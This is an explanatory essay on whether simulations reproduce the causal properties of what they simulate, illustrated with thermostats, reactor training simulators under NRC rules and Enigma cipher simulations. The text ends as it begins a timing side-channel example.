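# Whether a Simulation Reproduces the Causal Properties of What It Simulates

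## The question and four ways in which two systems can be equivalent

A simulation is a process that people use to represent another process as it unfolds. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began running simulations on computers just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Economists, epidemiologists and engineers now rely on them too. Some simulations seem to have the same powers as the thing they represent, while others plainly lack them.

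A computer model of a nuclear power plant can drive a copy of the control panel so that every dial reads just as it would in the plant, but the model splits no atoms, boils no water and generates no power. A computer model of a wartime cipher machine really does encipher: given a message and the right settings, it produces ciphertext that the holder of a real machine can decipher. Both models match their originals at the controls, so that match alone cannot explain why only the second does what its original does.

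### Simulation, target and interface

Philosophers of science have proposed many definitions of simulation. Stephan Hartmann's 1996 definition, included in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, is that one process imitates another. In 2004, Paul Humphreys required that the computation represent its object correctly. Alvarado dropped that requirement in 2023 because a technical device can fail at its task and still be the device it is. This seems right, since a weather simulation that predicts sun on a wet day is still a simulation, though a bad one. To allow for such failures, we can define a simulation as a process whose states someone uses to represent the states of another process as it unfolds. The *target* is that other process, or the system in which it takes place.

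One system simulates another only for someone who uses it to represent the other. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, assumes that a system can simulate another for one person but not for the next, and applies this to a coin toss. An observer asks a language model to flip a coin, reads the word "Heads" as the coin landing heads, and compares the answers with a mental model of the coin in which each side comes up half the time. The simulation succeeds for that observer when the two distributions agree, exactly or within a chosen tolerance. The test doesn't involve the real coin's workings, which the observer can't directly access in Simmons's set-up. Calling a process a simulation therefore describes how someone uses it, without specifying which of the target's causal powers it has.

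Comparing the two systems also requires choosing which inputs and outputs to compare. Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000), in *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, a chapter from a textbook on the theory of simulation, describe a system as a black box that interacts with the outside world only through its ports. The chosen set of inputs and outputs is the *interface*. A reactor's interface might include only the switches and dials of the control room, or also the steam pipe, and this choice will matter a good deal to whether the two systems count as equivalent.

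### One thermostat and its copies

An idealised thermostat can be used to distinguish four grades of equivalence. It has a metal strip that bends when the room is cold and straightens when it is warm, and a relay that switches on the heater when closed. Both parts update simultaneously once a minute. The strip responds to the room's current state, while the relay closes if the strip was bent just before the update and opens if it was straight. The heater therefore runs one step behind the strip. The input is whether the room is cold or warm, and the output is whether the relay is closed or open.

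Two systems are *input-output equivalent* when they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs at a stated interface. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the thermostat's strip and relay with an electronic logger that stores every reading since installation and each minute sends the heater the second most recent one. If both devices start in a warm room, they will give the same outputs through any sequence of cold and warm spells. A recording of last Tuesday's switching would not be equivalent to the thermostat, because it would match only on a day with Tuesday's weather.

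Zeigler and colleagues point out that knowing a system's structure is enough to work out its behaviour, but that more than one structure can usually produce the same behaviour. Their example is the cloning of IBM's personal computer. Engineers observed the machine at length, inferred its behaviour and designed a different structure that behaved the same way, which got them around the patents.

Whether two systems are input-output equivalent depends on the interface, meaning what we count as their inputs and outputs. If the thermostat's output is an on or off signal, a program on a laptop can match it. If the output is a current strong enough to run the heater, the laptop needs a relay to match it. The relay acts here as a *transducer*, a device that turns a signal into a physical effect or the reverse.

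*Structural equivalence* is stricter. It requires that the internal states of the two systems match one to one and that matched states always lead to matched states. The thermostat has four internal states, because the strip and the relay each have two positions. The logger can't match them, because it enters a new state every minute as its log grows. A chip with two bits of memory can. Its strip bit stores the position of the strip, and its comparison bit stores whether the strip and relay agree. Together the two bits determine the relay's position, so each of the chip's four states corresponds to exactly one state of the thermostat. A designer can wire the chip to change states in step with the thermostat, however the temperature changes.

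Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains in software, define the difference between these two grades in a footnote. A system with input I has a state x that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and gives an output O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if their outputs agree for the same inputs, within a tolerance. The simulation is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states.

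The tolerance is a problem for chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom note that three neurons are enough for chaos. Under the strict definition, then, nobody could simulate a brain. They suggest a looser standard that only requires the copy's error to stay below the noise already in the brain.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, relax the matching in another way. They let one state of the emulated system correspond to a set of states of the emulating system, provided that the sets do not overlap and that each set leads to the right successor. By this definition the logger does emulate the thermostat. Grouping all logs that end in the same two readings gives four groups, which succeed one another exactly as the thermostat's four states do. Some grouping is unavoidable, since "strip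 bent" already covers countless arrangements of atoms. But grouping the logs hides what makes the logger internally different from the thermostat, so the one-to-one rule is better for questions about a system's internals.

The two-bit chip matches the thermostat state for state, but no single part of it plays the role of the relay. If the thermostat's relay is wedged shut, the heater stays on whatever the strip does. Holding either of the chip's bits fixed does not have this effect. If the comparison bit is held at "agree", the signal to the heater copies the strip bit, so the heater still switches on and off with the room's temperature, but a minute early; if it is held at "disagree", the heater is on in a warm room and off in a cold one. If the strip bit is held instead, the signal still changes with the room's temperature.

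A simpler chip, with one bit for the strip and one for the relay, passes this test. It is *interventionally equivalent* to the thermostat, meaning that the two also respond alike when someone changes corresponding internal parts from outside. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) makes the same distinction by comparing a circuit of two binary registers that feed each other with a loop-free circuit that has separate components for every time step. Their outputs agree up to a fixed number of steps. But to hold one register at a value, an experimenter has to intervene on one component in the looped circuit and on a whole row of components in the loop-free one. Kanai and Ma are interested in consciousness, but the distinction holds for any circuit.

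Even the plain chip differs from the thermostat in many ways. A strong magnet near the case can pull the thermostat's relay shut but doesn't affect the chip. The relay also clicks, and its contacts spark and wear. Another thermostat from the same production line has all these properties. This is *physical duplication*, in which the copy has the same material make-up as the target at a stated level of detail. The level needs stating because two steel bars can have the same composition and shape while only one is a magnet, because of how tiny magnetic regions inside the steel line up.

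### Powers and descriptions

The strip bends because its two metals expand and shrink at different rates, and it would bend even if nobody had thought of using it in a thermostat. Its power to bend is an *intrinsic causal property*, which is a power to produce effects that a system has because of its physical make-up, however anyone describes it. A reactor's power to boil water is another example.

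A 1 in the chip's strip bit means "cold" only because someone describes it that way. An engineer could rewrite the manual so that 1 meant "warm" without changing the chip's physical behavior.

Computers that run simulations have intrinsic causal properties, like everything else. A computer running a reactor model heats the room with all the power it draws from the socket, and it would produce about as much heat running a model of a glacier. This heat comes from the computer's own physical make-up and is unrelated to the heat in the model, which exists as numbers that someone reads as temperatures.

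Carrying out a particular computation is a disputed case that falls between these clear ones. Wolpert and Korbel show that many physical systems count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer decodes their states. That makes computation look like a matter of description. Kanai and Ma answer that some ways of dividing up a system's states belong to the system itself. To qualify, a division must have transitions with physical causes, respond lawfully to interference, and survive any relabelling of the variables.

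Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, has a stricter standard for equivalence. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a computer of 117 logic gates that simulates a system of four gates, and calls the two "functionally equivalent but not ontologically equivalent". According to the theory, two systems can function identically and still differ in their intrinsic causal properties.

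### Emulation, replica and a false friend

An *emulation*, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, mimics the internal causal dynamics of its target at some level of description, whereas a simulation mimics only the outward results. A *replica* copies the target's physical form, and counts as a physical duplicate if it copies that form in enough detail.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Matching past outputs is weaker than input-output equivalence because the diary covers only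 a small fraction of the possible inputs, and the model can fail on the rest.

Under the broader definition of simulation given above, an emulation is a simulation if someone uses it to represent its target. Sandberg and Bostrom also offer a looser wording, in which an emulation has all the "relevant properties" of a system and a simulation has only some. This wording is less helpful because calling a model an emulation then assumes that nothing relevant is missing, which is usually the point in dispute.

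Physicists have not settled on one usage either. *Simulation Quantization* (Wolman, 2015) distinguishes "extensive" simulation, in which only inputs and outputs must agree, from "intensive" simulation, in which the internal behaviour must agree too. David Deutsch and Richard Feynman both wrote about perfect or exact simulation, but Wolman finds the extensive sense in Deutsch's work on quantum computers and the intensive sense in Feynman's.

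Theoretical computer scientists use "simulation" in a different sense, for a relation between transition systems, which are sets of states with labelled moves between them. One system simulates another if it can match every move the other makes and keep doing so from the states they reach. The relation may hold in only one direction, because the simulating system can have extra moves. It can also hold without anyone using either system to represent anything.

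### The question in a form that has an answer

Whether a simulation reproduces the causal properties of its target depends on which property is meant and how closely the simulation matches the target. It is therefore better to ask whether a particular grade of equivalence E guarantees a particular property P, meaning that any two systems equivalent in grade E either both have P or both lack it. A single pair of equivalent systems that differ in P shows that E does not guarantee P, while showing that it does requires an argument that P depends only on what E holds fixed.

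Kanai and Ma prove that if a property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, then any system with the same organisation also has that property. They acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate. The hard part is showing that a property anyone cares about depends only on this organisation.

For the cipher machine, let P be the power to turn a message into the correct ciphertext, and let E be input-output equivalence at the level of letters. E guarantees P, because P is a fact about which letters come out when which letters go in. For the nuclear plant, let P be the power to boil water, and let E be input-output equivalence at the control panel. Here E does not guarantee P, because the computer model is equivalent to the plant at the control panel but cannot boil water. If the interface also includes the steam pipe, E does guarantee P, but the computer on its own is no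 longer equivalent to the plant.

Two systems can meet a higher grade of equivalence and still differ in P. The plain chip matches the thermostat part for part but does not click. Even an exact physical duplicate can lack a property of the original. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery, because a genuine note's status depends on where it came from rather than on its physical make-up. A system can also have P when its grade of equivalence does not guarantee it. For example, a laptop with a relay and a heater attached will warm a room.

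Whether a simulation can stand in for its target is a separate, practical question that depends on the purpose. ACIMS, a modelling and simulation centre in Arizona, defines a model's validity as a relation between the model, the system and an "experimental frame", which is roughly the conditions under which someone observes them. At the most basic grade of validity, no experiment possible within the frame shows a difference between the model and the system beyond an acceptable tolerance. Trainee reactor operators work within such a frame and benefit from a simulator that involves no fission, but the same simulator is useless to a town that needs electricity.

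## Simulated reactors

A nuclear reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases energy along with two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the power stays constant. *Reactivity* measures how far a reactor is from this balance. It is zero at constant power, positive when each generation of neutrons outnumbers the one before, and negative when the chain reaction is dying out. Operators can change it by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons. More than 99 per cent of the new neutrons come out at the instant of fission. The rest, the *delayed neutrons*, come seconds or minutes later from the decay of certain fission fragments called precursors. Delayed neutrons are few, but they slow the chain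 reaction enough for people and machinery to control it.

### Two equations for a reactor

The *point-kinetics equations* describe how the power changes over time. They treat the whole core as a single point and, in their simplest form, put all the precursors into one group:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) n − λC

Here n is the number of neutrons in the core, which is proportional to the fission power, and C is the number of precursors. ρ is the reactivity, β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, and λ is the rate at which precursors decay. Λ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next, around 20 microseconds in a water-cooled reactor. The term with ρ − β covers the prompt neutrons, which appear at the instant of fission. On their own, they would die out whenever ρ was smaller than β. The term λC adds the neutrons that decaying precursors release.

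Suppose that β is 0.0065 and λ is 0.08 per second, so that a precursor lasts 12.5 seconds on average. The reactor is running steadily with n₀ neutrons, and the precursors are supplying βn₀/Λ neutrons per second. An operator then withdraws a control rod slightly, which raises the reactivity from zero to 0.001. For the first few hundredths of a second the supply from the precursors hardly changes, and n climbs to a new level n₁ at which the prompt losses balance that supply:

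((β − ρ)/Λ) n₁ = βn₀/Λ, so n₁/n₀ = β/(β − ρ) = 0.0065/0.0055 ≈ 1.18

The power has jumped by 18 per cent. After that it can rise only as fast as the precursors build up. The balance between prompt losses and delayed supply still holds, more or less, so n is about λΛC/(β − ρ). Putting this into the equation for the precursors gives

dC/dt = (λρ/(β − ρ)) C

which means that C grows exponentially and n grows with it. Both increase by a factor of e, about 2.72, in every interval of

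(β − ρ)/(λρ) = 0.0055/(0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds

This interval is the reactor's *period*. The power doubles about every 48 seconds, which gives an operator time to notice and push the rod back in. If all the neutrons were prompt, the period would be Λ/ρ, or a fiftieth of a second, and the power would double about 70 times a second.

A computer can solve these equations with ordinary arithmetic and send the result to a dial. Training simulators use more elaborate models, commonly with six groups of precursors and separate calculations for different parts of the core, but the needle still jumps by about a fifth and then climbs, doubling every 48 seconds.

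### One watt or 3,000 megawatts

The equations don't specify how much power the reactor produces. Multiplying both n and C by any constant k multiplies every term on both sides by k, which cancels. So if a pair of curves for n and C solves the equations, the same curves multiplied by three billion do too.

Physicists run small research assemblies at about one watt, while a large power station produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat. Suppose the two have the same values of β, λ and Λ, and each gets the same step in reactivity. Power relative to the starting level then follows the same curve in both, and after a minute the equations give 2.8 watts for the assembly and about 8,500 megawatts for the plant.

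In the terms of the thermostat example, the two reactors are structurally equivalent at the level of detail of the equations, because each state of the assembly matches the state of the plant with three billion times as many neutrons and precursors. They are also interventionally equivalent, because removing half the precursors from each core would reduce the power of both by the same fraction. But the plant raises enough steam to supply a city with electricity, while the assembly produces too little heat to keep a cup of tea warm. At this level of description, then, neither grade of equivalence guarantees that a system can boil water. This failure has nothing to do with computers, since both systems are real reactors that split atoms.

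A defender of structure could object that the equations are too simple, because they ignore temperature. As the fuel heats up, the uranium-238 in it absorbs more neutrons and the reactivity falls, which is why no plant would really reach 8,500 megawatts in the example. A simple way to include this is to let the reactivity fall in proportion to the rise in fuel temperature T, and to let the temperature follow

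K dT/dt = P − h(T − Tc)

where P is the power, K is the heat capacity of the fuel, and h measures how readily coolant at temperature Tc carries the heat away. Multiplying the power alone now changes the behaviour. The plant's fuel heats up and its power levels off, while the one-watt assembly stays cool and its power goes on growing for several more minutes.

This distinguishes the two reactors but still doesn't fix the amount of power. If we multiply K and h by the same constant as the power and the precursors, the temperature follows the same curve. Feedback therefore ties the power to the heat capacity without fixing the scale of either. In a real core, the material sets the scale, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fuel and that mass has a definite heat capacity in joules per degree. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the heat capacity, and could enter a value a billion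 times smaller even though nobody could build such a reactor.

### What a simulator shares with the plant

A control-panel simulator can reproduce whatever depends on the order and timing of signals. The simulated power climbs with the right period, alarms sound in the right sequence, and a trainee has as much time to act as an operator in the plant would.

The trainee's errors also carry over, but for a different reason: the trainee is real. Someone who misreads a water level on the simulator has misread an actual gauge, and may well misread the matching gauge in the plant. The trainee has all the intrinsic causal properties of a reactor operator because he or she already is one or soon will be.

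What the simulator lacks is everything that depends on the fuel:

- It has no heat from fission and no radiation. A trainee who makes a serious mistake damages no fuel and exposes nobody.
- It has no decay heat, which is the heat that fission fragments go on releasing after the chain reaction has stopped. A plant that was running at 3,000 megawatts still produces around 200 megawatts just after shutdown and more than 30 an hour later. A simulator can calculate and display these figures, but when the instructor switches it off for the night there is nothing left to cool.
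- It has no burn-up, the gradual consumption of fuel. The plant uses up about three kilograms of fissile material a day, and its response to the controls shifts over the months as the fuel changes. The simulated fuel changes only when a program calculates the change or someone loads new data.

Some of these absences are useful for training. An instructor can simulate an accident that would wreck a real plant, then reset the simulator and repeat the accident the same morning.

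### Adding a heater

Attaching a transducer might seem to give a simulator the missing heat. Suppose an engineer puts an electric heater in a tank with ten litres of water and sets it to produce one watt for every megawatt in the model. When the model runs steadily at 1,000 megawatts, the heater produces one kilowatt, and the water warms by about 1.4 °C a minute if no heat escapes. The engineer then adds 0.001 to the model's reactivity. The heater's output jumps to 1.18 kilowatts and climbs to 2.8 kilowatts within a minute, and the water is then warming by about 4 °C a minute.

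The water does get hotter, and the model controls how quickly, but the energy comes from the electricity supply. If someone unplugs the heater and leaves the computer running on its battery, n keeps rising in the model but the water stops warming. A heater ten times as powerful would warm the water ten times as fast with no change to the program. A recording of the earlier run would drive the heater just as well as the live model until someone moved a control rod, because the recording would not respond to the change.

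To match the plant at the steam pipe, the heater would have to draw 3,000 megawatts of electricity. A plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat delivers only about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, so powering one imitation would take three such plants. The imitation could be input-output equivalent to the plant if the interface is the control panel and the steam pipe, but not if it also includes the grid connection. Even with its own turbine, the imitation would draw about 2,000 megawatts more from the grid than it returned.

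The two also differ when the grid fails. The heater goes cold, but the reactor continues to produce decay heat after it shuts down, which is why nuclear plants keep backup power for their cooling pumps.

### Simulators in operator licensing

A full-scope training simulator is a working copy of a plant's control room, with computer models in place of the machinery behind the panels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the people who operate them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC staff judged that simulators that closely matched a particular plant would significantly improve training. According to the NRC's inspection manual, in 1987 the commission told every plant to have a simulation facility for operating tests and refresher training by 26 May 1991.

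Applicants for a licence could be tested on a simulator, but they had to gain their required experience at the controls of the plant itself. In 1999 NRC staff set out the case for changing this. Plant owners pointed to lower costs and to the wider range of manipulations trainees could try on a simulator. The staff added that, in a controlled setting such as an accredited training programme, a plant-specific simulator faithfully replicated the plant's environment and characteristics. The NRC changed the rule in 2001, and applicants can now gain part of the required experience on a simulator.

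The conditions are in section 55.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 55.46). The simulator must be "plant-referenced", which, according to the definition on FindLaw, means that it models the systems that operators of one particular plant deal with in the control room, including the operating consoles. The government's online text, eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities*, also requires the simulator to show the expected plant response to what the operator does and to the normal, transient and accident conditions it was designed for. It must also have enough scope and fidelity for the exercises listed in other sections of the regulations.

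Two further requirements apply when the simulator replaces manipulations on the real reactor. Its nuclear and thermal-hydraulic models must replicate the plant's most recent core load, meaning the fuel now in the reactor. The plant's owner must also have demonstrated that trainees can complete significant manipulations without exceptions to the procedures, exceptions for the simulator's performance, or departures from the approved scenario. The first requirement is needed because the simulator has no fuel to burn up, so someone has to update its models when the real core changes.

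The owner must test the simulator for as long as it is in use, keep each set of results for four years or until newer ones replace them, and correct any discrepancies. A simulator that is not plant-referenced needs the commission's specific approval before anyone can use it for an operating test, and the application must describe the simulator's performance tests and give their results.

Even a plant-referenced simulator only partly replaces the plant. Under FindLaw's *§ 10.55.45 Operating tests*, an operating test includes a walkthrough of the plant as well as the session at the controls.

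In practice, the standard of "expected plant response" is somewhat flexible. Part 55 of the regulations, as published in the eCFR, defines performance testing as a comparison with the plant's "actual or predicted" performance. For scenarios with neither kind of data, the NRC's answers to common questions describe a minimum check in which experts confirm that the key readings moved in the expected direction, that every expected alarm and automatic action occurred, and that no unexpected ones did.

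The regulations therefore require something close to input-output equivalence at the control room, over a finite list of conditions and within a tolerance. They don't require the simulator to produce heat, and they require its internal models only to replicate the characteristics of the current core, which affect what appears on the panel. This standard is sensible for its purpose, because the NRC wants to preserve the trainee's skill, and the trainee learns about the reactor through the control room.

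### When the simulator at River Bend was wrong

On 25 December 2014 the reactor at River Bend Station in Louisiana scrammed (shut down rapidly). The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2015), a letter with a notice of violation, concluded that the operators had learned the wrong things because of faults in the plant's simulator, and that this had complicated their response.

The notice lists three faults. The simulator had the wrong leakage rates for the feedwater regulating valves, which control the flow of water into the reactor vessel, so it misrepresented the flow and water level after a scram. It also gave the wrong alarms for the loss of a motor-generator set in the reactor protection system, and it incorrectly modelled the controller of the startup feedwater regulating valve. The NRC rated the matter as having low to moderate safety significance. Entergy, the plant's operator, agreed that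 there had been a violation, and a spokeswoman told NBC DFW that the company had corrected the problems.

None of these faults concerned fission. The simulator's lack of heat and radiation did no harm, but a badly modelled leak did. This supports the view that the match at the control panel is what matters for training. It also shows that the match is hard to secure, because a test programme can only sample the situations that might arise. An error in a leakage rate may have little effect on the panel during normal running, when the valves are open, and then matter a good deal after a scram. Such an error could also pass the experts' minimum check if the water level moved in the right direction at the wrong speed. The wrong alarms should have been easier to catch.

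The simulator also affected a real reactor, although it contained no fuel and was not connected to the plant's controls. It did so through the operators, who brought habits from the simulator to the control room. The NRC calls this "negative training".

In an earlier finding, the NRC reported that River Bend's simulator had also made a control rod drift in a scenario where the plant conditions gave no reason for it. The NRC's *Summary of July 12, 2005, Public Meeting with Industry Focus Group* says that inspectors found a number of problems with fidelity and testing at other US simulators in the years after the 2001 change.

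### Simulators for reactors that do not exist yet

The United States is rewriting its reactor regulations, largely under Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which directed the NRC to modernise them. In July 2026, 10 CFR 55.46 still had its 2001 text, but that may change. Slides from the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) list Part 55, which contains it, among the parts under revision. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul that would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule, but at that time the proposal was still due in July.

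The NRC is also updating its advice on how to meet the existing rule. In April the NRC (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to simulation facilities that takes account of a newer industry standard for training simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5-2018. According to the draft, the term "simulation facility" covers not only full control rooms but also commission-approved devices that simulate a single task or a limited part of the plant.

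A separate set of regulations for new reactors, Part 53, became final on 30 March 2026. One of its sections, eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, applies to plants whose safety does not depend on operators acting during an accident. Their operators must practise at the controls, but can do so on a simulation facility instead of the plant. The fidelity requirements closely follow those of 10 CFR 55.46, with two notable differences. An owner who finds a discrepancy can either correct it promptly or justify why it will not reduce the simulator's adequacy. And before the plant receives its first fuel, the simulator's models can replicate the intended fuel load.

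The provision for intended fuel allows training to begin before a working reactor exists to copy. Companies are already ordering simulators for new designs. GSE Solutions is building a full-scope simulator for Hadron Energy's Halo microreactor programme, according to Halldale's *Nuclear Reactor Developer Commissions High-Fidelity Training Simulator*.

For a plant with no operating history, though, performance testing can only compare the simulator with predictions from other models. Laboratories that certify nuclear weapons without test explosions have a similar difficulty. If the simulator and the models used to check it share a mistaken assumption, the comparison will not reveal the error. This could easily happen with valve leakage, because it depends on how well a particular valve seals and how worn it is, which nobody can measure before the valve is installed.

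## Simulated cipher machines

A cipher machine replaces each letter of a message with another, in a way that only someone with the right settings can easily undo. The best known is Enigma, which the German engineer Arthur Scherbius invented as a commercial product. The German military used it as its main cipher system in the Second World War, and programmers have since written many simulations of it.

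### How Enigma works

Pressing a key on an Enigma sends a current through the machine and lights one of 26 lamps, which shows the substitute letter. Palloks, in *Enigma simulation in Javascript/HTML*, describes the route:

1. The current passes through the *plugboard*, where cables swap some of the letters in pairs. If a cable joins A and T, an A continues as a T.
2. It crosses three or four *rotors*. These are wheels with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wires inside, which carry each letter to a different one.
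3. It reaches the *reflector*, which joins the letters in 13 pairs and sends the current back.
4. It returns through the same rotors in the opposite direction and through the plugboard again, and lights a lamp.

Each key press also turns the right-hand rotor by one place, which changes the whole substitution. Once per revolution, a notch on this rotor advances the middle rotor, and the middle rotor advances the left-hand one in the same way. The rotors work much like a car's mileage counter, except that in most models of the machine the middle rotor also advances whenever it moves the left-hand one. Dalton and Stamp (2023), in *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning*, calculate that because of this "double stepping" a three-rotor machine returns to its starting position after 26 × 25 × 26 = 16,900 letters. Without it, the machine would take 26³, or 17,576.

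### An Enigma with six letters

An Enigma with one rotor and only the letters A to F is small enough to work by hand. Suppose its plugboard swaps B and C and leaves the other letters alone. Its reflector joins A with D, B with F, and C with E. The rotor's connections depend on how far it has turned:

| Rotor input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the first letter typed | C | E | F | B | D | A |
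| Output for the second | D | E | A | C | F | B |
| Output for the third | D | F | B | E | A | C |

The wires inside the rotor never change. Each step moves both ends of every wire back by one letter, so the wire that runs from B to E for the first letter runs from A to D for the second.

An operator types BEE. The plugboard turns the B into a C, the rotor turns C into F, and the reflector sends F back as B. The current then runs back through the rotor, entering at B and leaving at D. The plugboard leaves D unchanged, and lamp D lights up.

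For the next letter, E, the rotor gives F, the reflector gives B, and the return trip through the rotor gives F. For the last E, the rotor gives A, the reflector gives D, and the return trip gives A. The ciphertext is DFA, with the two Es encrypted as different letters.

The recipient sets the rotor to the same starting position and types DFA. The current retraces each path from the other end, and the lamps spell BEE. This works for any message. If S is the plugboard's substitution, R the rotor's and U the reflector's, then the machine's substitution is

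M = S R⁻¹ U R S

where the operations apply from right to left. Applying M twice gives S R⁻¹ U R S S R⁻¹ U R S. The two S's in the middle cancel, because swapping twice changes nothing. Then R and R⁻¹ cancel, then the two U's, and so on until nothing is left. The same formula explains why no letter ever becomes itself: the reflector would have to join a letter to itself, which in the real machine would cause a short circuit. Palloks calls this Enigma's most serious weakness.

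To simulate the machine, a program needs only the table, the two sets of swaps and a counter. For the first letter, it looks up C, F, B and D in turn and prints D. Someone with the wired machine can type in the program's output, DFA, and read BEE, because the machine works the same way wherever the letters came from.

The full-size machine is no different in principle, but the programmer must get the double stepping right. A program whose rotors turned like a mileage counter would match a real Enigma until the first double step and then produce gibberish. According to Palloks, messages had a limit of 250 characters. With the standard army rotors, a message of that length would include a double step about two times in five, so a few short tests could easily miss the error, much as River Bend's tests missed its leaking valves. Authentic messages are a better check. Erskine (1999) posted one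 from the German navy with its plaintext, partly so that people could test their simulators.

### A message from U-264

In November 1942 the British destroyer HMS Hurricane intercepted three German naval messages in the North Atlantic. The U-boats were using the M4, an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and this was during a ten-month period when Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, could not read their traffic. Ralph Erskine later published the three messages in the journal *Cryptologia*.

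Stefan Krah, a German violinist according to Discover's *Enigma*, wrote software to break them. As Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Stefan Krah's M4 Project and the Story of U-264* explains, the program tried every setting of the machine except the plugboard, which has too many possible arrangements. For each setting, it built up a plugboard by changing one plug at a time, deciphering the message again, and keeping the change if the result scored better as plaintext. Krah spread the work over a large network of volunteers' computers, which broke the first message in less than two weeks.

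The server log that Krah published, dated 20 February 2006, lists the rotors, their starting position VJNA, ten plugboard pairs and a text beginning "vonvonjlooks". *Von* is German for "from", and Hartwig Looks commanded the submarine U-264. Looks reported that a depth-charge attack had forced the boat to submerge, then gave the enemy's last known position and the weather.

The researcher Dan Girard had already seen the message in U-264's war diary, which records the same grid square, course of 220 degrees and falling barometer. As expected from a real Enigma, none of the ciphertext's 232 letters stands for itself, although two unrelated texts of that length would match in about nine places. Krah's project broke another of the messages, which Krah matched to U-623's war diary. A separate project, Breaking German Navy Ciphers' *The Enigma Message Breaking Project*, broke the remaining one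 and has now read more than 70 original messages.

U-264 sank 62 years and a day before the log entry, presumably with its Enigma on board. Krah's software decrypted a message from that Enigma even though its only connection to the machine was the ciphertext, which a British ship had intercepted by radio.

### Why letters are enough

Krah's software only had to produce the same letters as the cipher machine when given the same letters and settings. The output could appear as lamps, ink or pixels, because a D is still a D when shown on a screen. Simulated electrical power is different, since a megawatt shown on a screen doesn't heat anything.

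Codebreakers relied on simulated cipher machines before they had computers. *Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) describes the *bomba*, a Polish codebreaking machine of 1938 whose eighteen wheels together simulated six Enigmas. American cryptanalysts built a working equivalent of Purple, a Japanese diplomatic cipher machine, without ever having seen one. They used it to read a long message that Tokyo sent its Washington embassy the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and they finished before the embassy did. Dalton and Stamp note that the copy happened to contain the same telephone switches as the original, but a copy with different switches that made the same substitutions would have deciphered the message just as well.

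Enciphering also depends on a convention about which physical states represent which letters. If someone swapped the labels on two of Enigma's lamps, the currents would not change, but the recipient would get the wrong text. The power to encipher therefore depends partly on how the machine's states are read, unlike the power to boil water, which is a purely intrinsic causal property. A program can have the same power if its states, though physically different from Enigma's, are read as the same letters. It is much harder to settle whether minds also depend only on organisation and not on material.

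A simulation of a system that enciphers doesn't have to encipher. Programmers who simulate a computer network that uses encryption can include the encryption or leave it out. Veselý and Zavřel (2021) set out the arguments in *Quality Control Methodology for Simulation Models of Computer Network Protocols*. With real encryption, the simulated messages are the same as those of actual equipment, so a physical router can take part in the simulation. But encryption requires a lot of extra code and slows the simulation down, and the programmer already knows which of the simulated parties can read which message. Veselý and Zavřel leave it out and fill the encrypted fields with a "magic string", a fixed piece of text that makes the simulated receiver treat the message as encrypted.

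Anyone who intercepted such a message could read it, so the simulation represents secrecy without providing it. If the programmers put the cipher back in, the messages would really be secret from people without the key. By contrast, no additional code would make a reactor simulation split atoms.

### What the program leaves out

An Enigma weighs roughly ten kilograms, its contacts wear, and its lamps burn out. According to Crypto Museum, a cable supplied the Enigma on the submarine U-124 with 4 volts. A simulator has none of these properties unless someone adds them. The simulator from Cipher Machines and Cryptology makes the right noises by playing recordings of an actual machine.

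Some differences also affect the letters. On a real Enigma with the lever mechanism, an operator can stop the rotors from turning by holding down one key until another is pressed. While both keys are down, two lamps light up. A program that accepts one letter at a time cannot reproduce this. Palloks's simulator also accepts settings that no real machine could have, such as the same rotor in all three places. The equivalence holds only for settings that both the machine and the simulator allow, and for operators who press one key at a time.

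Timing is particularly hard to copy. Veselý and Zavřel point out that a real router replies with irregular delays because its operating system keeps switching between tasks, and they don't think a simulation model can reproduce these delays accurately. The delays are a nuisance to a student of network protocols but can be useful to a spy.

### Two locks with the same answers

A *side channel* is a physical effect of a device, such as its timing, power consumption or radio emissions, that can reveal information missing from the device's official outputs. In a side-channel attack, someone measures such an effect to find a secret key.

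Suppose two electronic locks both store the key 73952618. Each accepts an eight-digit code and outputs yes or no. One, the hasty lock, compares the digits from left to right and outputs no at the first mismatch. The other, the steady lock, always compares all eight digits before it outputs anything. Each comparison takes one microsecond.

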